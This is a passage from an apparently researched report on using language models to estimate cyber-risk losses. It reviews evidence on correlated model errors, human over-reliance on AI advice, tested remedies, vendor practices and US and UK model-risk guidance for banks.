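Models can make similar errors and still disagree widely. If two models' estimates are each typically wrong by a factor of ten, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, the estimates will typically differ by a factor of about four. When one model estimates 27 attackers and another 175, as in Lorenz and Fritz's panels, their errors could therefore be highly correlated.

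Averaging the logarithms of those two estimates would reduce the typical error from a factor of ten to about nine. If the errors were independent, the error would fall to a factor of about five. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates, so a firm that cannot tell which model is best loses no expected accuracy by averaging the estimates instead of picking one at random. The gain may be small, however, and the average can hide how far apart the estimates were.

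The firm should therefore still look at the individual estimates. If two of them differ sixfold, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 2.4 or more.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested whether combining models improves forecasts, using 15 models from eight developers and 94 questions from the prediction market Manifold that were resolved after all the models' training had ended. The simple average of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always answering 50%. Averaging could not remove the errors that the models shared.

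Douven then used 160 older questions to learn a weight for each model. The weighted combination scored 0.241 on the new questions, slightly better than always answering 50%. A model's weight depended more on how much its errors differed from the other models' errors than on its accuracy. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

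Few firms have 160 past losses to learn such weights from, though an insurer might have enough claims to do so for loss magnitude.

Another option is to combine language models with methods that do not use one. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes an investment system in which AI agents run 21 methods of building a portfolio. Ang and colleagues warn that if all the agents use the same language model, its errors could turn those methods into "a single hidden bet". They recommend using models from several developers alongside conventional calculations, but they have not tested how much this helps.

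For the manufacturer, the conventional calculation could be an insurer's count of ransomware attacks on similar firms, divided by the number of firms it covered. This rate will have errors, since the policyholders may differ from the manufacturer and the attacks happened in the past. But a language model is unlikely to make the same errors, as long as the analyst does not show it the count before asking for its estimate.

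## Experiments on people who are given a model's estimate

A model's error reaches the manufacturer's loss forecast only if someone accepts the model's figure. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. An analyst can distrust a model and still copy its figure to save time. Under-reliance is the opposite error of rejecting or discounting output that would have improved the decision.

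### Measuring how far advice moves people

Researchers often study both errors with the judge-advisor design, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) divides into three stages. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

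Suppose an analyst estimates the manufacturer's typical ransomware loss at $2 million, sees a model's estimate of $6 million, and revises to $5 million. The analyst moved $3 million of the $4 million between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 3 / 4, or 0.75.

Whether a weight of 0.75 on the model's estimate is too much depends on how accurate the model is relative to the analyst. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight is the analyst's error variance divided by the sum of the two error variances. This weight is 0.5 when they are equally accurate, 0.8 when the model's typical error is half the analyst's, and 0.2 when it is twice the analyst's, but nobody knows which case applies to rare losses.

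Weight of advice also requires a first estimate, so the design cannot directly measure what analysts do when they see the model's figure before forming a view.

### Evidence of too little reliance

Research from before chatbots found that people can trust algorithms too little or too much. Some experiments found algorithm aversion, in which people judge an algorithm's mistakes too harshly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found algorithm appreciation, a preference for advice from an algorithm over advice from a person. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Logg's team and others found that professional forecasters trusted algorithms less than laypeople did, which made the professionals less accurate. Experienced radiologists were also more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted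 their first diagnosis.

Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, found that students relied too little on an early chatbot model, GPT-3.5. The 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions, stating how likely they thought each option was before and after seeing the model's advice. When the advice was attributed to an "AI chatbot" and included no justification, students typically gave it a weight of about 0.33. A student who raised the recommended option from 40% to 60%, for example, gave the advice that weight by moving 20 of the 60 points available. Zhang estimates that the students gave the advice less than half the weight it deserved.

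The students learned the correct answer after each question, and they gave more weight to advice when earlier advice had been more accurate. They also relied on it slightly more in unfamiliar subjects. Calling the adviser a human "expert" instead of a chatbot made no significant difference.

People probably lose more accuracy by ignoring a good model now than they did then. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best AI systems now roughly match superforecasters, so most people would forecast public events better by deferring to one of them. No comparable record justifies deferring to a model's estimate of a loss at a single manufacturer.

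### Executives and Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, tested nearly 300 managers and executives. They showed each one a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and asked for a private forecast of what the price would be in a month. They then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the question with colleagues or to consult ChatGPT, with instructions not to talk to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

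Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while the discussion group lowered its forecasts by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than its first, and the discussion group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. The discussion group became less likely to do so.

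The experiment gives better evidence of how consultation affected forecasts than of how it affected accuracy. Every participant forecast the same share price on the same date, so the accuracy result depends on what one stock did in one month. If Nvidia had risen sharply, the more optimistic group might have been more accurate. Because participants were randomly assigned, the $7.31 gap between the groups' revisions can be attributed to the different kinds of consultation. But no group revised its forecast without consulting ChatGPT or colleagues, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from each.

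Decimals are also an imperfect measure of confidence, since someone who copies a figure from ChatGPT may copy its decimals too.

The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data. Chen and colleagues found that language models extrapolate too far from past returns and are too optimistic about shares, so ChatGPT may have encouraged participants to assume that Nvidia's rise would continue. If a model extrapolated from the manufacturer's quiet years in the same way, it would lower a ransomware estimate.

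### Comparing three advisers

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, compared advice presented as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert, which are sources a firm's risk analyst might also consult. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand. In an online game, 69 university students played city managers and forecast such things as the number of applications to a grant programme. Each student played 32 rounds, for a total of 2,208.

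Only the first six rounds compared the advisers one at a time, with 138 responses for each. Liu and Sinchaisri measured reliance in two ways:

| Adviser | Single weight that best fits all responses (95% confidence interval) | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Company's AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

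The company's AI had the most influence on the first measure and the least on the second. The first measure gives more weight to rounds in which the advice was far from the participant's own forecast. The intervals overlap widely, and each adviser appeared on different tasks in a fixed order, so the results don't show that people trust any one of the three advisers more than the others.

When participants saw advice from both AIs, they weighted their own first estimate at 0.35, the company's AI at 0.37 and the personal AI at 0.28 in their final forecasts.

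On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the average error in the first eight rounds fell from 69.4 to 45.6 after participants saw the advice. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again.

Other experiments suggest that a model's arguments matter more than its label. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with either a language model or another person, each of whom had to argue for an assigned answer. The students adopted the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. The model in this study could write its own arguments, whereas Liu and Sinchaisri's advisers gave prepared figures and Zhang's two advisers gave advice from the same model.

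People may prefer an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred a model's advice on donations to a person's, but the amounts they gave did not differ between those who received a model's advice, a person's advice or none.

### Explanations and overrides

Risk software can give a reason beside each figure, which should in principle help the analyst notice a bad figure. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people experienced in buying or evaluating used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, after seeing the car's photographs, its specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI's verdict was correct for 75% of them, as judged by three independent car experts.

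Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

| What participants saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Overrode the AI when it was wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Verdict and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
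| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

More information made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so correct decisions rose mainly because the AI was right three times out of four. With a less accurate AI, the same increase in agreement could have reduced correct decisions. The effect of explanations on correct decisions was statistically significant, but the effect of the separate verdicts was too small to establish.

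The separate verdicts had an effect mainly when they agreed. Mishra and colleagues had set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement did not indicate greater accuracy. Participants still treated it as a reason to accept the overall verdict. An analyst could make the same mistake when five simulated experts that run on one model agree.

The AI's advice was correct in 75% of cases. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of all cases, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. They rejected 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not enough to make overriding worthwhile. Participants were right in 64% of cases and would have done better by always following the AI.

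At those rates, overriding would improve decisions only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. An analyst who overrides a loss estimate faces the same trade-off without knowing the model's accuracy. Mishra and colleagues also didn't ask participants for their own judgment before showing them the AI's verdict, so they could not tell whose judgments the advice had changed.

Explanations can help people when the reasoning is easy to check. Zhang found that written justifications helped students distinguish correct from incorrect exam answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. An analyst can quickly check a sum in a rationale, but not a claim that mid-sized manufacturers face "moderate" attacker interest.

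### When a model's help improves forecasts

In Schoenegger, Park and colleagues' (2024) *AI-Augmented Predictions*, 991 people answered six questions about future events with the help of a language model. One group used a model instructed to follow superforecasters' methods, and another used a model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (the usual frequencies of similar events). A control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

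People who used either of the two stronger models made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group's. When the researchers left out one question with extreme results, the gain was 41% with the superforecasting model and 29% with the overconfident one. The experiment suggests that even a flawed model can help, but it used only six questions, and everyone, including the control group, had a model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment does not show why the forecasts improved.

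Schoenegger's team also tested whether the models made people's forecasts so similar that the crowd's average became less accurate, and found no consistent evidence of this. An insurer that averages its policyholders' estimates would want a test with more questions.

How people use a model may matter as much as whether they use one. In the pilot study *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) analysed 77 people's forecasts on live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. People without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, while the models alone scored 0.055 (lower is better).

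The people who used AI fell into three groups:

- Twenty-four mostly adopted the model's answer and scored 0.104, better than people without AI but worse than the models.
- Nine used the model to check a guess they had already made and scored 0.317, worse than if they had always answered 50%.
- Nine reasoned back and forth with the model, questioning it and adding considerations of their own, and scored 0.038.

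Ming sorted people into these groups after watching how they worked. The third group also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so the results don't show that an average analyst could forecast as well by copying its method. The smaller groups had only nine people each, so a few unusual forecasters could have had a large effect. Ming plans a larger trial that assigns people to methods where possible.

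Groups can benefit too, although the evidence is thinner. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), people and AI agents traded in prediction markets on whether scientific findings would hold up when repeated. The mixed markets were at least as accurate overall as markets with only people or only AI. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) reports that teams with AI agents did better on one kind of sports forecast than teams without them, but the difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.050). The study suggests that the agents may not help when team members are largely guessing, as people often are about rare losses.

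### How over-reliance could arise in a risk team

Suppose the manufacturer's risk software fills in a loss event frequency of 0.1 attacks a year, with a paragraph about the industry and the firm's backups. The analyst would have estimated 0.3, but nobody asks for the analyst's estimate before showing the software's.

The fluent rationale that comes with the figure makes it look carefully considered. Mishra and colleagues' results support this, since explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong advice. There is less evidence that precision itself persuades people. The executives gave more precise forecasts after using ChatGPT, but that experiment did not test whether they would have trusted a rounder number less.

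An analyst given a model's estimate may accept it without forming a separate one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes research on automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load. An analyst with dozens of fields to review may be under that kind of load.

Small obstacles can also change what people do. In some of Liu and Sinchaisri's rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character one, although the longer codes came later, when people may have been tired. In risk software, by contrast, the estimate is already in the field and the analyst has to do extra work to question it.

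It may take years to learn whether an estimate of 0.1 was reasonable. Jones and colleagues tested the effect of missing feedback most directly. Students answered 30 two-choice reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. The fifth conversation showed how much the students still trusted the model.

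Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation adopted the reliable model's answer 67% of the time and the unreliable model's 21% of the time. For students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they did not learn to distrust the model that had been consistently wrong. That model had instructions to persuade people of false answers, which a firm's model would not normally have. The questions were also unlike loss estimates, but loss estimates offer even fewer clues that an adviser is wrong.

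Feedback did not completely remove the problem. In one experiment, the last conversation was about a question the student had felt unsure about. Even after four wrong answers and four corrections, the unreliable model persuaded 61% of students. Across all groups, students' average confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

Finally, a reviewer sees the analyst's figure before judging it. This resembles Murray and colleagues' study, in which one cybersecurity expert screened simulated experts' estimates. None of the experiments described here tested such reviewers, so the expected effect is inferred from anchoring in people and from the judge-advisor results.

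A weight of 0.65, the highest estimate from Liu and Sinchaisri's game, can illustrate this inference. If the analyst starts from 0.3 and moves 65% of the way toward the model's 0.1, the result is 0.17. A reviewer who would also have said 0.3 and moves 65% of the way toward the analyst's 0.17 ends at about 0.22. The reviewer has moved 42% of the way toward the model's figure without seeing it, and the two estimates look like independent support for a lower frequency. If the analyst simply accepts 0.1, the reviewer ends at 0.17.

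### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking people to commit to an estimate before they see the model's is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes someone think before continuing. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which such steps reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. This failure matters for risk teams because predicting violence is closer to estimating rare losses than most of the other tasks are.

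People can also end up defending their first estimate. The nine people in Ming's pilot who used the model to check an earlier guess did worse than people without AI. They chose this approach themselves, so the result is weak evidence against requiring a first estimate, but it suggests that analysts should also have to explain any large gap between their estimate and the model's. A written first estimate would at least let the firm calculate the weight of advice and see which analysts always adopt the model's figure.

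Having a model state its uncertainty has helped only modestly. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people are less likely to accept a wrong answer when the model begins with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the wording. For loss estimates, the stated ranges would need to be corrected, because models' 90% intervals are usually too narrow. A narrow range might reassure an analyst more than a single figure would, though these studies did not test that.

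*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts that encouraged people to deliberate while reviewing an AI's plan for a writing task. The prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most without adding to mental load, but participants thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful. A firm that chose between such prompts by asking its staff could therefore pick a less effective one.

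A model can also withhold some of its advice. Wolczynski and colleagues had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes declined to. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves financially expert were more likely to accept advice from the selective AI than from the one that always gave it. Other participants tended to be less likely to accept the selective AI's advice.

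When the AI always gave advice, the self-described experts accepted less of it as the session went on, although all of it was appropriate. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's recommendations with their own judgment. Selective advice could therefore reduce under-reliance among confident analysts, but the AI in the experiment withheld advice at random, so the result does not show that a model could identify which loss estimates to withhold.

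Ming tested a more extreme version on 30 other people, using a model that asked questions and never gave an answer. Those who would otherwise have copied the model's answer scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI, so they lost the benefit of its forecasts. Slightly more people reasoned back and forth with the model, 30% compared with 21%. Satisfaction was between 1 and 2 on a 10-point scale.

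Another approach is to adjust the advice to offset a known error. Liu and Sinchaisri set the company AI's figure as far from the true answer as the personal AI's figure, but in the opposite direction. The average error was 24.9 with the adjustment and 30.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The adjustment also required knowing the true answer, which a firm would not know when estimating its own losses.

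Quick feedback had the largest effect in these experiments, and a firm can provide some of it. It could give analysts some questions with known answers, such as what a recent outage cost, and then show them how far off their own estimates and the model's were. Analysts might learn to distrust a poor model, as the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment did. They might also learn to trust a model that is good at estimating common outages and then follow it too closely on ransomware.

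## What firms do and what supervisors require

Experiments can show how people respond to a model's estimate, but not how often risk teams receive one. The available evidence on how firms use models comes from a survey of banks' controls, a few practitioners' accounts of their own methods, and vendors' descriptions of their products. The survey is the strongest evidence, although it did not cover loss estimates.

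### What surveys have measured

Risk.net, a trade publication, surveyed banks about generative AI. Its topic page *Large language models (LLMs)* reports that a third of banks keep no logs for their generative AI models. Few systematically review prompt logs, and larger banks concentrate on higher-risk uses. Most banks have an AI governance committee, but responsibility is fragmented.

Risk.net's summaries of the findings do not give the number of banks that answered. If 30 did, the true share of banks without logs could plausibly range from about a fifth to a half.

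A log matters for loss estimates because it records the request as well as the reply. If a model proposed a low range for ransomware losses after an analyst pasted in last year's figure, a reviewer could find that figure in the log, remove it and ask again. A bank that kept no log might not even know that the range came from a model.

No published survey appears to report how many risk figures come from a language model, how often analysts change those figures, whether analysts write down their own estimates first, or how many firms use the same model. Without this data, it is hard to say how much damage shared errors could do. Suppose that, among 50 firms, any two firms' errors have a correlation of 0.7 if both use a particular model and 0.2 otherwise. The 50 firms are then equivalent to about 4.6 independent estimators if none uses the model, 4.3 if ten do, 3.0 if 25 do, and 1.4 if all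 50 do.

Even a well-designed survey could undercount the use of language models, because an analyst may not know that risk software used one to fill in a field. A firm could count its own cases by noting whether each input in its risk register came from a record, a person, a model, or a model's figure that a person then edited.

### What practitioners advise

In his 2025 talk *From Gut Feel to Good Data*, Martin-Vegue gave three rules for using AI in cyber risk work. Analysts should use it to speed up tasks they already understand, assume its output is wrong until they check it, and leave the final decision to a person. He based the rules on a year of his own experiments, and the slides include no error rates.

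His test for the first rule is whether the analyst can tell when the AI is wrong. If not, the analyst shouldn't use it for that task. The manufacturer's analyst could tell if a model had miscounted lost laptops, but not if it had estimated ransomware attacks at a third of their true frequency. By this test, a model could search for evidence about ransomware but should not supply the range. Martin-Vegue's checklist also includes "No invented data", which leaves subject-matter experts to fill the gaps.

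Martin-Vegue also suggests cross-checking critical output with another AI. This could expose a made-up citation, but it gives weak support to a loss range if both models make the same errors. He tells analysts never to enter confidential company data into public AI tools. That is sensible, but without details of the manufacturer's backups, a chatbot can only estimate losses for a typical firm. He allows broader use with models that a firm hosts itself or has under contract.

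Martin-Vegue's 2026 book, *From Heatmaps to Histograms*, sorts evidence into external data, internal data and expert judgment. In the preview, he writes that one external base rate, one internal signal and one expert's range can be enough for a first estimate. He also writes that asking experts for a low, a typical and a high figure reduces anchoring. This may not hold for language models, since Jhang found that asking for several estimates reduced anchoring in one model and increased it in another.

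The book describes a chief financial officer who forwards news of a competitor's ransomware attack and asks what a similar one would cost. An analyst who pastes the article into a prompt introduces an anchor before estimating begins.

### Using a model to challenge an estimate

Elseware's research tool TrustAgent uses the model more narrowly, to look for evidence against a person's estimate. In *Industrialising the challenge process*, Patrick Naim describes three steps. A search agent looks for sources that could challenge the estimate. The system then compares what each source measured with what the scenario describes, and classifies the source as supporting the estimate, contradicting it or irrelevant.

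The second step is the hardest. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of an attack that disrupts a bank's services for more than four hours at 5%, and a report lists 300 attacks on 1,000 banks. If only one attack in 30 lasted more than four hours, and no bank suffered two of those, the comparable figure is 1%, which suggests that 5% is too high. Counting all 300 attacks would give 30% and make 5% look too low.

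In the same interview, Nedim Baruh, head of operational risk measurement and analytics at JPMorganChase, said banks might want such a tool because independent expert panels are hard to assemble and validation teams, which check a bank's models, typically question scenario assumptions every year or two. Baruh was speaking in a personal capacity, so the interview is not evidence that JPMorganChase uses the tool. Naim called the tool "more of a research framework than a product", and neither man gave results.

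The method requires a person to commit to an estimate first, which should limit over-reliance, but the model is given that estimate when it weighs the evidence and could anchor on the 5%. It also relies on the same published reports whose flaws could mislead a model asked for the number directly. Naim adds that language models interpolate from existing knowledge, which makes them partly backward-looking. They may therefore be least able to challenge an estimate for an event with no precedent.

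### What vendors offer

*How to use AI with Monte Carlo simulation* (2026), a guide from Lumivero, which makes the simulation program @RISK, goes further than Martin-Vegue or Naim by advising risk teams to let language models propose initial probability ranges where experts are uncertain or unavailable, and to have experts check those ranges. The guide summarizes a webinar by the risk consultant Manuel Carmona, who found that models' output agreed with expert judgment and other sources in the vast majority of cases. The guide doesn't give the number of cases.

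Carmona also gave an example of model output that wrongly described @RISK as not supporting the Fréchet distribution, a curve for extreme values. A user can check this in the program's list of distributions, but no one can look up the correct range for a rare loss.

Lumivero's longer sample prompt usefully requires the model to explain each range, cite a verifiable source or state that none exists, and ask about missing information before starting. But it also has the model review the department leaders' existing probabilities, propose new ranges, and flag entries that anchoring may have distorted. Because the existing probabilities are in the request, they could anchor the model's own ranges too.

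The prompt specifies a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum rather than a 90% interval. If an analyst entered the manufacturer's 90% interval of $0.5 million to $8 million as a strict minimum and maximum, the simulation would never produce a loss above $8 million, although the interval implies that 5% of losses exceed that figure.

SAFE sells software that automates FAIR analyses and is the technical adviser to the FAIR Institute. The institute published *SAFE CEO Saket Modi FAIRCON25 Keynote*, Copeland's account of a speech by SAFE's chief executive. SAFE also worked with MIT on the withdrawn paper about AI and ransomware.

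Modi argued that manual estimates use "subjective inputs to get objective outputs". SAFE replaces much of that work with telemetry, which is data it collects automatically from a firm's security and IT systems. It collects this data through more than 200 integrations, about 150 of them generally available, then runs tens of thousands of simulations in seconds. Users can click from a total down to the threat actors, the effectiveness of controls and the individual cost drivers.

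Copeland's account does not specify whether a language model, a statistical model or a table of industry figures turns this telemetry into frequencies and dollar losses. Telemetry could show that the manufacturer has unpatched servers, but not, by itself, how often criminals will attack or what a week without production would cost, so those numbers have to come from another source. Clicking on a cost driver helps only if the user can see where its value came from.

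The answer also affects a benefit Modi described, noticing a sudden change in a score. If a language model produces the inputs, the score could change because the model responded differently to the same question. A customer could test this by running the analysis twice on identical data.

### The guidance that US regulators replaced

Banks have to manage the risk that their models are wrong. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance first issued in 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

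The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that "applies statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as that in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance.

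The guidance is not enforceable. The OCC bulletin that announced it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

### Does a model's loss range fall inside it?

Suppose a bank's analyst asks a language model for a 90% interval for cyber losses and enters the interval into a Monte Carlo model that the bank uses to judge how much capital it needs. The guidance does not cover the language model, but it does cover the Monte Carlo model, because that model applies statistical theory to produce quantitative estimates, and the interval is one of its inputs.

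In their guidance, the agencies list the quality of inputs among the factors that determine a model's risk and include a critical assessment of inputs in model testing. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgment, they recommend comparing its results with real outcomes to evaluate that judgment. The section on vendors also covers "parameter values" bought from third parties. The most natural reading is therefore that the bank should question the range as it would any other input, though no regulator appears to have ruled on this.

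How the bank uses the range makes a difference:

| How the range is used | Language model | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst enters it into a Monte Carlo capital model | Outside | Inside, with the range as an input |
| A vendor supplies it as a parameter for that model | Outside | Inside, and the vendor section also applies |
| An analyst multiplies average frequency by average magnitude in a spreadsheet | Outside | Probably outside, as simple arithmetic |
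| An AI agent makes the estimate and runs the simulation | Outside | Unclear, because the agent is excluded but simulations are not |

In the spreadsheet case, the guidance may cover neither the estimate nor the calculation, even if managers use the result for a large decision. Only the bank's general risk management duties would then apply.

A bank could reach a more lenient reading. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the definition of a model is narrower than it was in 2011, and the consultancy KPMG writes that the change allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping", or removing many tools from the list of models a bank tracks. If a bank removed the language model from its list and recorded the range as "expert judgment", the people validating the capital model would have no reason to ask whether a language model had produced it.

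Validation is difficult even when a bank accepts that the range is covered. The agencies expect banks to understand the data behind a vendor's model but acknowledge that vendors may withhold it. They also recommend back-testing, which needs a larger number of severe losses than one bank is likely to have.

In April the OCC said the agencies would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In June, Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reported that the agencies still planned to issue it "in the near future". The request does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), from September, concerns a separate consultation on banks' relationships with suppliers.

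### What examiners look for

The OCC partly filled the gap in November. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI because the April guidance covers other kinds (OCC, 2026). Risk management is among the uses it lists.

Examiners are to consider the consequences of a failure, how much the bank lets the AI do by itself, and the degree of human oversight, not how sophisticated the technology is. The OCC's example is that a simple agent allowed to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A model that proposes a loss range is hard to classify this way because it only drafts a number, but that number could affect how much capital the bank holds.

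Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists several considerations relevant to loss estimates. Banks may have a person approve output before using it, and may govern the data created by prompts and outputs as well as the data they give the system. They may monitor average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm. The firm notes that the framework sets no new requirements for banks.

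State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that their umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. Federal regulators have also been questioning banks directly about Chinese-developed technology, AI agents in cyber defence and control over autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. These reported concerns are about attacks and loss of control, not the numbers in a bank's risk reports.

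### A broader definition in Britain

The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. The clearest contrast for loss estimates is with Britain. In its 2023 supervisory statement SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into output. Under this definition, the inputs may be qualitative or based on expert judgment, and the output may also be qualitative.

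The British statement does not exclude generative AI, in a footnote or elsewhere, though a bank could still argue that a chatbot's reply is not a quantitative method. The statement was written for banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, so it doesn't cover every British firm that might ask a chatbot for a loss range. Neither the British statement nor the US guidance applies to the manufacturer, whose controls are whatever its managers, insurer or auditors ask for.

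### How far the advice and rules address the failures

The table lists the measures that come closest to addressing each failure.

| Failure | Practitioners and vendors | US guidance and examiner framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Ask experts for a low, typical and high figure; have the model flag anchored entries | Assess inputs; govern data created by prompts |
| Training-data contamination | Demand sources and check that they exist | Test on data from outside the development sample and period |
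| Error correlation | Cross-check with another AI | Consider assumptions, data and methods that several models share |
| Overconfidence | Ask for ranges and have the model flag uncertainty | Compare estimates with outcomes |
| Over-reliance | Verify output and leave decisions to people | Independent challenge and human approval |

The usual remedy for over-reliance, the problem that gets the most attention, is to have a person review the output. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, reviewers overrode wrong advice less than half the time and also rejected some correct advice. The agencies' idea of "effective challenge" is more demanding, because the challenger needs expertise, independence and enough standing to force a change. Even such a person could anchor on a figure they had already seen.

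None of these practitioners or vendors recommends measuring how often outcomes fall within a model's ranges, although overconfidence is the failure with the most direct evidence. Comparing estimates with outcomes would reveal it, but the guidance excludes the language model itself, so a bank would have to run this test voluntarily or as part of validating the capital model.

Requiring sources works better for figures a model has found than for figures it has estimated. Neither requiring sources nor testing on later data corrects the unreliable loss reports the model learned from.

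The largest omission is error correlation between firms. The agencies ask each bank to consider dependence among its own models, and Morrison Foerster mentions internal reporting on "concentrations". A bank that did both would still not learn that its competitors had taken the same low estimate from the same model. Only someone who sees many firms' estimates and their origins, such as a supervisor or an insurer, could discover that, and firms that keep no logs could not show where their estimates came from.
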